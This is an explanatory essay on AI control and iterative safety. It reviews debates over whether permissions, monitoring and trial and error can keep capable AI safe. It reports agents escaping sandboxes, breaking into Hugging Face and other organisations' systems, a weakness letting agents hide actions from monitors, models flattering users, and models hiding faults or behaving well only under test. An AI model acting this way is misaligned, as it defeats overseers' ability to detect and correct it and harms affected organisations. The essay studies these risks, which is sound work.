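Narayanan and Kapoor argue that safety depends on power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. In the disaster people fear, as they describe it, growing ability gives AI systems power, and that power leads to loss of control. Researchers who worry about superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, doubt that anyone can stop very capable systems from gaining power, so they work on alignment to keep powerful systems from acting against people. Narayanan and Kapoor want to intervene earlier, by keeping capable systems from gaining power. For example, a model that could run a power station better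 than its operators has no power over the station until someone connects it to the controls.

A critic replies in *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) that intelligence and power have always gone together. Powerful people are not always the cleverest, but they hire clever people such as physicists, and an AI system could hire people and other AI systems. The July break-in at Hugging Face gives this reply some support, because permission limits an agent only to the extent that the agent can't get around it.

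Narayanan and Kapoor's argument therefore does depend on a limit to AI's ability, though a different limit from LeCun's. They consider control manageable because they expect that AI will not be meaningfully more capable than people who are using AI. For example, they predicted that AI would not clearly beat trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. The critic compares this view to Garry Kasparov's in chess. Kasparov argued for years that a human with a computer would beat the strongest computer alone, but from about 2013 the human partner was useless. Narayanan and Kapoor had already set chess aside as a game in which speed is decisive. The critic's better example is predicting protein structure, where speed was not the obstacle. Human efforts levelled off at about 40% accuracy, and the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%.

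That is good evidence that AI isn't generally limited to human ability, but predicting a protein's shape doesn't give a system access to anything new. The abilities that threaten this argument are narrower, mainly finding flaws in software and persuading people. AI could become superhuman at many other things without making permissions harder to enforce.

### Control without alignment

Narayanan and Kapoor think people can control AI systems before anyone has solved alignment, and they wrote in the guide that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They expect human approval of every action to fail, either because the approver will start agreeing to everything without checking or because a less careful rival will win the business. They borrow instead from computer security and the engineering of hazardous industrial plants.

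Suppose an agent pays a company's invoices. Under the rule of least privilege, it can read invoices and pay approved suppliers from one account, and nothing else. A circuit breaker halts all payments if the day's total passes a set sum. Each payment can be reversed for 24 hours, a second and simpler program flags unusual ones for a person, and an auditor samples the log every month. These controls don't require the agent to have good intentions, and they would also limit a dishonest clerk.

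They also think alignment is the wrong main defence against misuse, because a model often lacks the information it would need to recognise misuse. A model asked to write a persuasive email cannot tell whether the user is marketing shoes or stealing passwords. That depends on what the user's other software does with the text. Spam filters and browser warnings catch the phishing later, as they did when people wrote the emails.

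The AI Futures Project, whose scenario *AI 2027* describes AI overtaking humans within a few years, accepts such controls as a way to buy time. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, that a good password will protect you from everyone except Mossad, and argues that a sufficiently capable AI system would be that kind of opponent. Spy agencies have excellent computer security and still worry about whether their own staff work for the enemy, since no access rule fully makes up for a disloyal insider.

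Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, has used nearly the same comparison to recommend controls. *The urgency for a large, well-armed AI defence force* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports his argument that companies should treat AI systems with access to sensitive data as potential insiders, and keep access controls, logs and testing independent of the model. Narayanan and Kapoor add that defenders can examine the inside of an AI system they suspect, which spy-catchers cannot do with a person. But a defence built for clerks will not necessarily hold against spies, and the two sides of the debate disagree mostly about how soon AI will resemble spies.

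### Who pays for granting too much

Someone still has to apply the controls, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to do so largely out of self-interest. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it took the order literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal, and its owner would switch it off and send it back for redesign. On this view, a system would have to behave well in many small jobs before anybody gave it the autonomy to do a large one.

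Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is self-driving cars. Waymo, which had a reputation for caution, became the leader in both safety outcomes and the market. Uber's self-driving unit had a notoriously lax safety culture. One of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018, and Uber gave up the unit in 2020. Cruise, owned by General Motors, expanded aggressively in San Francisco. In October 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits that month, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024. Tesla had also been aggressive, and the essay left open how much that would hurt it. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that poor safety caused much of the commercial failure. They give regulators a small but useful role, since the threat of losing a licence discouraged carelessness.

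Four companies are a small sample, and Waymo also had an early start and funding from Google's parent company. In both accidents, a pedestrian was hurt before the company faced consequences. Still, unlike the Comet's history, the case shows a firm losing permission to operate after an accident that killed nobody.

The essay contains a counterexample. Social media companies adopted recommendation algorithms that have been blamed for many harms, and competition from TikTok pushed them further in that direction. Neither customers nor regulators punished them much. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the difference partly to how easily people can trace the harm. A car crash has an obvious cause, whereas researchers still dispute what a news feed does to its readers.

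Agents could resemble either. India's computer emergency team announced in autumn 2026 that models under evaluation had reached the live systems of Indian organisations and read business records. According to The New Indian Express, none of the affected organisations seems to have noticed, and the public advisory did not name the AI companies. A company cannot lose customers over an intrusion that nobody traces to it, and the people whose records the models read had not granted the models any autonomy.

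Another weakness of relying on commercial caution is that businesses hesitate to use agents largely because agents fail at their tasks. Kapoor and Narayanan helped write a paper, described by the Berkman Klein Center (2026), that proposes measuring an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy, because reliability has lagged. As reliability improves, businesses have less reason to withhold permissions. Most buyers would consider an agent good if it completed every job, even if it very occasionally exceeded its instructions.

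### Resilience or prevention

Where self-interest falls short, Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to regulate the uses of AI and build resilience, meaning society's capacity to absorb harm. This means stronger software defences, screening of orders for dangerous biological materials, protection for whistleblowers and compulsory reporting of incidents. They oppose what they call nonproliferation, which would restrict powerful AI to a few licensed developers. They argue that if everyone depends on a few models, one flaw exposes everyone, much as computer worms spread across the world's Windows machines in the 2000s.

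In a May 2026 essay in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) add that limits on nuclear weapons were at least partly enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium. AI has no such bottleneck, and they think hostile states can match the leading models within months. They were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts their account of slow effects on jobs but not of risk. Thompson argues that models can develop dangerous abilities their developers didn't expect, and that this justifies governments in keeping some products off the market.

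Resilience suits harms that a society can absorb and learn from. Relying on it therefore assumes that failures will be survivable, which is the first condition for trial and error. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that some measures they favour, such as releasing models openly, could make a superintelligent system harder to control if one existed. They call a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. The AI Futures Project replies that a pandemic was also speculative in this sense in early March 2020, and that waiting for certainty was the wrong response.

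### Competition and the boldest users

Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence of caution comes largely from hospitals, courts and insurers. The AI Futures Project objects that the boldest users determine how quickly AI is adopted, and that many of them use it without asking their institutions. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and another in which lawyers' use of AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. A company that waits for proof of safety may also lose to a competitor that doesn't.

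Narayanan and Kapoor answer that such surveys mix trivial uses with serious ones. In the American Medical Association's survey, most doctors used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. On competition, they point out that the owners of American steamboats, mines and meatpacking plants competed to cut safety costs until regulation made them bear those costs.

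Both sides are counting consultations, in which a chatbot can comment on a diagnosis but cannot prescribe anything. Even the 76% figure is therefore weak evidence of how readily doctors would let an agent act. The history of regulation is more relevant, and it supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that such races can be ended. It supports them less on timing, because some of the industries involved killed people for decades before their races ended.

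### Do agents spread faster than machines?

An agent can arrive overnight in a software update, whereas electric motors needed wiring and new buildings. The growing number of ready-made tool connections also makes agents easier to integrate. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the delay between a product's existence and its availability has gone, but think this has made diffusion only slightly faster. Availability is a poor measure of use. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, yet it accounted for 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

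Newer figures are mixed. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) found in August that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) cites Census Bureau data showing that the share of all American firms using any kind of AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. At that pace, half of them would use AI in a little under five years.

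The flat profit figure is what we would expect from the electrification story, in which companies install the technology before they reorganise around it. But agents are spreading quickly in large companies, and neither survey shows what those agents may do without asking. For safety, these permissions matter more than the number of users. A company may need twenty years to reorganise around agents, but it can give one of them the password to its email in a minute. So the diffusion argument is stronger as a forecast about the economy than about autonomy. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge this for deliberate misuse, noting that an attacker does not have to wait while organisations slowly adopt the technology.

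As long as institutions decide what an AI agent can access, their slowness to adopt AI is a real safeguard. *AI is Not Normal Technology* therefore overstates its case when it argues that slow adoption is evidence only about institutions and not about AI itself.

### Use inside the developers

AI companies are the users least affected by these delays. They can run a new model on their own work the day it is ready, they face little regulation, and nobody understands the tools better. The AI Futures Project bases its forecast on this. It expects AI systems to speed up AI research until they improve themselves, and to reach extreme abilities before the rest of the economy has adapted to the previous generation of models.

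Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many limits on an AI system's power come from laws, access rights and the time real experiments take, so a system can't remove them by improving its own design. They say in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if self-improvement succeeds. Their reply is about how quickly AI could transform the world outside the laboratory. It applies less to safety inside the laboratory, where the company building the system also decides what to let it do.

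According to the guide, the benefits and risks of AI arise when it is deployed, "not when it is developed". But the agents that broke into Hugging Face were still under evaluation. In September, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), who also wrote the guide, conceded in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

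## Learning from released systems: how AI developers practise refinement

The companies that build the leading models practise a form of gradual refinement that they call iterative deployment. They release increasingly capable systems in steps so that they can learn from each release how to make the next one safer. OpenAI made the best-known case for this approach in 2023 in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. OpenAI wrote that it would be delighted if people who thought the risks were fictitious turned out to be right, but that it would act as if the risks were existential.

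OpenAI distrusted plans made in a vacuum because most expert predictions about AI had been wrong. It preferred to put weaker systems into use and see what happened, so that problems would come up while the stakes were low and governments and the public would have time to adjust. It hoped this would leave as few "one shot to get it right" situations as possible.

OpenAI proposed to improve safety and ability together, rather than work out safety before systems act on their own. It wrote that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models, which means that an ability has to exist before researchers can learn to control it. The plan has no stage at which safety is finished and autonomy can begin. Correction has to keep pace with ability throughout, and OpenAI accepted this when it wrote that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress must increase.

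### One point in a series

By 2025 OpenAI had tied the plan to the assumption that AI progress is continuous. It had once pictured AGI as a sudden moment when AI went from solving toy problems to changing the world, but *How we think about safety and alignment* described the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. If AGI came in a single leap, developers could only rehearse for it, and they would have to treat weak systems with more caution than those systems seemed to deserve. If progress is continuous, developers can best learn how to make the next system safe by studying the current one, and releasing it helps them do so.

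OpenAI cited GPT-2, its 2019 language model, as an example of excess caution. It first published only a small version because it feared misuse. It then released larger versions, and published the full model in November after finding no strong evidence of harm. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, disputes the example. He argues that the gradual release was already iterative deployment, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*. He seems to be right, since OpenAI monitored each release before publishing a larger version.

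The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz draws a different lesson from the episode in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. People at the time demanded an immediate open release of the full model, which nobody could have reversed. He argues that the fear looks silly only in hindsight, and that a company that learns from it never to react early will react too late to something that grows exponentially.

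Mowshowitz supports iterative deployment for now, with proper precautions. His main objection is that continuous progress can still contain what he calls phase changes, points at which the old precautions stop working or no longer fit the threat. He expects safeguards to fail around the time failure becomes much more dangerous, because the same new ability often causes both. One such point comes when the last person is removed from a process. Suppose an agent does nineteen of the twenty steps in running a company's network, and an engineer who does the twentieth sets the pace and sees everything that goes through. Then a new model learns the twentieth step, an improvement no bigger than the previous ones, and the network runs at machine speed with nobody watching.

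OpenAI conceded part of this in the same statement, where it called lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for future ones. It also said that if a model became too risky to release normally, the company might test it in secure settings, give it only to trusted users, or release tools the AI had made instead of the AI itself. With the last option, the public would not be using the system, so the company would have to learn about its faults some other way.

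### From test to release and back

*Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes how the loop now works at OpenAI. Researchers first train and test a model in sandboxes, then employees use it for practical work, and finally outside customers get it. The model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. Early on, when nobody can yet count on the model's alignment, OpenAI relies mostly on the sandbox and on monitoring. A model in real use needs access to real files and accounts, so safety has to depend more on alignment and on limits on permissions.

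In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and praise foolish plans. Automated tests and a trial with some users had looked good. A few expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but the company went ahead. Users complained, and within three days OpenAI began withdrawing the update. It later added flattery to the faults it checks for before a release.

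All four conditions for trial and error held in that case. The fault was survivable for nearly everyone, users noticed it, OpenAI worked out roughly what had caused it, and the company corrected it before anything worse happened. Because the model ran on OpenAI's own servers, the company could also replace it everywhere at once. Mowshowitz thinks developers can responsibly move much faster with closed releases like this one than with open releases, which they cannot replace in this way.

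OpenAI has used the same loop on systems it had not released. IT Brief New Zealand reports that OpenAI paused one internal deployment, then brought the model back with limited access and deliberately strict controls. Over the following weeks, OpenAI adjusted the controls and saw no serious circumvention.

### Thresholds and the promise to stop

A loop of this kind needs a rule for when to stop. Developers wrote such rules as capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which they must have particular safeguards in place. Thresholds are attractive because the company decides what would be too dangerous before it has a finished model and a launch date to protect. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three policies with such thresholds and found that all of them set conditions for halting both development and deployment if safeguards were inadequate.

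OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two thresholds. A model reaches High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could open unprecedented ones. The company applies these thresholds to biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. The *Preparedness Framework* itself requires sufficient safeguards before a High model is released. A Critical model also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, the company's leaders decide, and a committee of the board oversees them.

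The framework had two weaknesses that turned out to matter. First, OpenAI listed long-range autonomy only as a research category, because it did not yet meet the criteria for a tracked risk. A model could therefore become much better at acting alone for long periods without crossing any threshold. Second, the rule about safeguards during development applied only to models classed as Critical, and OpenAI had not classed any model as Critical when its agents broke into Hugging Face. In August, OpenAI was preparing a new version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*.

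Competition weakens such rules too. *Η OpenAI θα αλλάξει τους μηχανισμούς ασφαλείας* (Liberal.gr, 2025) relays a TechCrunch report that OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly admit the adjustment, and make sure it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

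Anthropic had made the firmer promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023, which committed it to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards were not ready for them. The 2025 version, which *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* compares with other laboratories' plans, also promised an "affirmative case" that Anthropic had identified and reduced the main risks from models with misaligned goals. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. Under it, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The new policy relies instead on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

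A reasonable argument for the change is that if only the most careful company stops, less careful ones take the lead, and the world may be no safer. But the change makes the promise weakest when the race is closest, which is when a company has the most reason to cut corners.

### The pauses of 2026

In 2023 OpenAI promised to change its plans significantly if releasing models came to do more harm than good. The blogger Scott Alexander criticised this in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, comparing it to an imagined promise by ExxonMobil to do everything environmentalists wanted as soon as climate change became a real threat. The events of 2026 were the first serious test of such promises, and both OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work.

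| Developer | What stopped | When | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Use of its leading models in research clusters, where they could run code or reach the internet | From late July | Varied; some work was still paused on 18 August |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Announced 18 August | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Start of the hold not announced |
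| Anthropic | Outside cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Announced 31 August | Several weeks |
| OpenAI | Training and tool use for its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | 11 days |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next Claude model | November to January | At least six weeks, as planned |

In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that has a model attempt tasks and strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for the pause: the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that OpenAI's upcoming model, Astra, might be Critical for cyberattacks.

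OpenAI used part of the time to extend its monitoring, which had not previously covered every training and test run in which models used tools. In the new system, small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) it produces. They pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. Staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false; otherwise they are expected to pause the activity. An hour would be much faster than in July, when OpenAI took days to notice. The monitoring takes a lot of computing power, though, about a fifth as much as the work it monitors.

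These measures did not prevent the next escape. In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused again, this time more broadly. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company blocked internet access and set teams of its own agents to break out of their sandboxes. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that the agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out routes that are harder to exploit or that the monitors would detect.

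One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. Brotli's programmers had fixed the underlying mistake in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but they had not released a new version, so for months the fix protected hardly anyone.

A defender of iteration can fairly say that OpenAI found these faults by trying and repaired them, and that nothing irreversible happened. But OpenAI also decided for itself when it had done enough. On 22 October, three weeks after training resumed, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year. They had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards. The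 Straits Times notes that the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

The pauses were also short. OpenAI's two training pauses totalled 25 days, which is between an eighth and a fifth of a doubling at the UN panel's rate of one doubling every four to seven months. OpenAI took longer to be satisfied with Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, and held it back from its planned October release.

### Safety cases before training

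On 28 September, during that month's pause, OpenAI proposed a stricter rule in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. Developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already proposed that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

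A threshold policy lets work continue until a test shows that the model has become dangerous. A safety case reverses the burden of proof by requiring the developer to give good reasons to think the model is safe before work continues. The safety case approach is closer to how nuclear engineers work than to how de Havilland built the Comet.

OpenAI's guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should remove training tasks that reward cheating and penalise models that exploit the test environment. They should store agents' records where nobody can alter them, and the monitoring system should automatically pause a run if it detects serious misbehaviour. Developers should also track evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, and decide what levels of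 it should block a run.

One guideline is that automated graders should not see the step-by-step reasoning of the models they score. If they marked a model down for writing that it planned to cheat, training might teach it to cheat without writing down the plan, and the monitors would lose their best evidence.

The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to the use of a finished model inside or outside the company. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power. It attributes this to the "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability". This explanation is close to Mowshowitz's objection, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that developers can learn from each system how to secure the next.

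In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, Long (2026) doubts that the method will work for highly capable AI. Long is a doctoral student with the safety engineers at the University of York, where Feakins and colleagues also work. Safety engineers begin by defining the system's boundary and operating conditions, and they usually assume that people will use it as intended. For a lift, the boundary contains the car, the cables and the brakes, and the conditions include a maximum load. Long argues that anyone who tries this with advanced AI soon runs into unsolved scientific questions in agent foundations, the theory of what agents are and how they make decisions.

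The July incident shows the difficulty. The agents reached Hugging Face's servers, which would have been outside any boundary OpenAI drew around its test. A boundary around everything such an agent might reach would have to include much of the internet. OpenAI's answer is to enforce the boundary by training its frontier models without live internet access. That may well work for training, but customers want agents that can go online.

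### Faults that stay inside the company

Iteration also depends on people reporting what goes wrong, but a developer that reports a fault may lose customers, have to stop work or have to answer to a regulator. GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, says in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* that current rules don't reliably ensure that companies report incidents or that anyone independent investigates them. California officials said that even the Hugging Face incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the European Union, whose rules do not require an independent investigation.

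OpenAI's record is better than these incentives suggest. It has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents and published embarrassing details of its security flaws, though it chose what to investigate. David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's major launches, resigned in October 2026, saying that AI companies were not being nearly careful enough. He thinks reform has to change the companies' culture as well as their rules. Mowshowitz agrees in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, arguing that people determined to game a rule will always find a way.

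A further criticism is that learning from released systems reveals little about systems that a company uses only internally, where several of the worst incidents of 2026 began. Developers have started to respond. OpenAI now requires a review before its own employees can use a model, and monitors all internal deployments that involve tools. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new model to help build later ones. Two weeks is enough to catch obvious faults, but perhaps not those that appear only in long projects.

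The waiting period matters because developers expect models to do more and more of the research. In *Built for broad benefit*, OpenAI wrote that AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of its research by March 2028, working with its staff. It believes it will need AIs to "iterate alongside us" to make enough progress on alignment. This could greatly speed up corrections, but it would also speed up the arrival of new abilities and leave people relying on AI systems to find faults in other AI systems.

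### Asking for more time

Anthropic's Dario Amodei concluded that the loop needed to run more slowly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, he asked for an extra year or two. He proposed putting outside evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to do the same.

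Amodei published a second part on 30 November. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January. The company was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security, and had fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. He called the six-week delay substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

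This goes beyond what Anthropic's own policy seems to require, because a lead of a few months at most is hardly significant. Six weeks is still far less than Amodei had asked for. At the UN panel's rate, an extra year would give safety researchers as much time as AI abilities now take to go through about 1.7 to three doublings.

Amodei also wants laws to make some of this compulsory. Developers would have to assess the risks before training a frontier model or using it internally, and regulators could block either step. Evaluators would have access similar to that of employees. These proposals target hidden faults and internal systems, which the voluntary loop handles worst.

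On the same day OpenAI proposed that the industry agree on limits to how far AI may surpass human abilities, with each limit rising only as safeguards improve. It pointed to the competitive cost of its September pause as a reason for common rules, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model. To compare models, OpenAI suggested using perplexity, among other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Over *N* tokens it is

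$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

where *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, and a better model would have a lower figure.

Perplexity suits such an agreement because it tends to fall fairly smoothly as models grow, and developers can measure it before they give a model any tools. But reinforcement learning and a better harness can make an agent much more capable without improving its predictions of ordinary text, so developers would need the other tests to detect those gains. Someone would also have to choose the perplexity at which to stop, and if monitoring fails abruptly rather than gradually, developers may learn little from earlier models about where to set it.

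## Why trial and error might fail for AI

John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, agrees with LeCun about how engineering usually works. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), he writes that people are good at iteration and that it works well in most fields. He thinks humanity will probably survive if iteration is enough to align AI. He therefore wants safety researchers to focus on the cases where iteration fails, because those are the ones in which AI would kill people.

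A reader objected in the comments that iteration does not simply work or fail. A technique might fix some faults, hide others, and still leave developers just safe enough. Wentworth replied that such borderline cases must be rare, because companies fix the faults their customers can see whether or not a safety researcher helps. He also put the chance that iteration alone would fail to align AGI close to 1. His essay doesn't support a figure that high, but it does describe several ways iteration can fail. These break different conditions for trial and error, which requires failures to be survivable, noticed, understood and corrected in time.

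### A sudden rise in ability

One widely discussed danger is a jump in ability. The first system after the jump would have to be safe on the first attempt, because developers would have had no chance to practise on anything like it. The mathematician I. J. Good described a possible mechanism in 1965. A machine cleverer than its makers could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Suppose a developer needs three months to test and correct a model, but one model finds a way to produce a much more capable successor every week. Each correction would arrive about a dozen models too late, so the fourth condition would not be met.

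Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, denies that automating AI research would be enough to produce superintelligence, and LeCun rejects sudden jumps altogether. They may be right, but Wentworth doesn't count a sudden jump among the most robust ways for iteration to fail, and his other examples apply even if progress is slow.

### Faults that training hides

Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays her developers a bonus when fewer error messages reach her dashboard and docks their pay when more do. The developers fix some bugs but find it easier to stop the program from reporting the rest. The dashboard improves, while customers suffer from faults that nobody at the company can see any longer.

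He thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has the same flaw. RLHF bases its scores on people's judgements of a model's behaviour, so training rewards whatever looks good to them. One system that was supposed to grasp a ball learned to hold its robot hand in front of the ball, which made a human judge think it had succeeded. That system was far too weak to deceive anyone on purpose, but a more capable one might also hide faults deliberately by behaving well whenever it recognises a test.

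If this argument is right, trial and error can fail because nobody notices the faults. Extra rounds of correction may even do harm, because each round removes only the faults people can see. Wentworth considers the objection that organisations reward concealment all the time and humanity has survived. He answers that twentieth-century organisations weren't powerful enough to wipe everyone out. A company that hides too many faults usually goes bankrupt long before it endangers the rest of society, but this protection depends on society being much stronger than the company.

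ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025 only partly fits Wentworth's account. Human approval rewards faults like flattery, but users noticed this one within days. OpenAI's later guideline that graders should not see a model's reasoning also shows that developers know about the problem. Experiments are needed to determine how well such precautions work.

### Questions nobody thinks to ask

Some dangers stay hidden because nobody looks for them. In another of Wentworth's examples, a man asks a future language model to design a cheap fusion generator that he can build in his garage. It works perfectly, and he publishes the plans. He never asked the model whether anyone could easily turn the design into a bomb. It would have answered yes, but nothing in his request called for that information. No amount of testing the machine as a generator would have revealed the danger.

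In *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*, an earlier post, Wentworth suggests that an AI system's designers could ask the important questions once, so that users don't each have to remember them. This helps, but the designers still have to know which questions to ask. They might ask the AI for those too. Wentworth responds to that idea with a story about a medieval lord whose enemy is making gunpowder. The lord sees only a man running water through dung and mixing the product with charcoal and sulphur. One AI adviser tells him the powder will explode. Another says the ceremony lets the enemy see distant places. The lord knows too little chemistry to tell which is right, so he fails the third condition, that engineers understand the cause.

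A defender of iteration could reasonably reply that the lord can throw a spoonful of the powder on a fire, see it flare up, and learn which adviser to take seriously. Wentworth accepts that the lord could experiment but thinks it unwise for him to follow a recipe he doesn't understand from an adviser he can't trust. A small test seems worth that risk as long as a spoonful of powder behaves enough like a barrel of it.

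Wentworth's historical example is leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly but slowly poisoned people. He argues that no laboratory test could have revealed the harm, since it took decades to appear, but there was early evidence. Leaded petrol went on sale in 1923, five workers at a New Jersey refinery died of lead poisoning in October 1924, and doctors warned publicly about the fumes in 1925. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. People noticed the danger fairly quickly but took almost a century to finish correcting it, so the example is more relevant to the fourth condition than to the second.

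Wentworth takes his deepest objection from Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try different arguments and keep the ones that work, but there is no such measure of success for helping Bob decide whether Alice *deserves* his vote. All four conditions assume that people can recognise a failure when they see one, and they may not be able to when a system is supposed to help them work out what they want. However, a critic in the comments pointed out that Christiano thinks this problem is much less likely to defeat iteration than Wentworth does.

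### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, mainly argues that trial and error works only when failure is survivable. He expects that at some point a system will be able to cause an irreversible catastrophe if its safeguards are wrong, and he calls the first such occasion the first critical try. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), he says that he doesn't consider the problem impossible and thinks ordinary science could solve it with a hundred years and unlimited retries. He and LeCun agree that engineers solve hard problems through repeated attempts, but they disagree about whether AI will allow enough of them.

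Yudkowsky sets out the argument most fully in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (May 2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. He begins with the Viking 1 lander, which engineers built to accept new software by radio because they knew they could never repair it on Mars. In November 1982, after it had worked there for six years, they sent an update to protect its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the program that pointed the antenna, which permanently cut off contact with the lander and left no way to fix the mistake. AI developers likewise count on being able to retrain a system or switch it off, and that ability could also fail.

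Yudkowsky's next case is the Mars Observer, a probe NASA lost in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. Investigators thought fuel vapour had probably leaked past a valve during the 11-month flight and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA knew the physics and had flown earlier probes, but no test on the ground could reproduce 11 months of weightlessness. He grants that the probe would have failed much sooner without this knowledge, but the knowledge wasn't enough to prevent the loss.

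He thinks AI developers face a wider gap than NASA did, because they can safely experiment only on systems too weak to overpower people. He compares this to lending somebody ten dollars to decide whether to trust them with a billion. A thief would return the ten dollars to get the billion. Similarly, an AI system with bad aims has a reason to behave well while people can still stop it. Good behaviour in weak systems is therefore weaker evidence about strong ones than a successful test is about a valve.

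Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, made this argument to a wider audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They call the two periods Before and After. People can observe a failure and learn from it in the first period, but a failure in the second kills them. A comment on *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* argues that gradual progress doesn't remove the problem: "Continuous motion between those points does not change the need to generalize across them."

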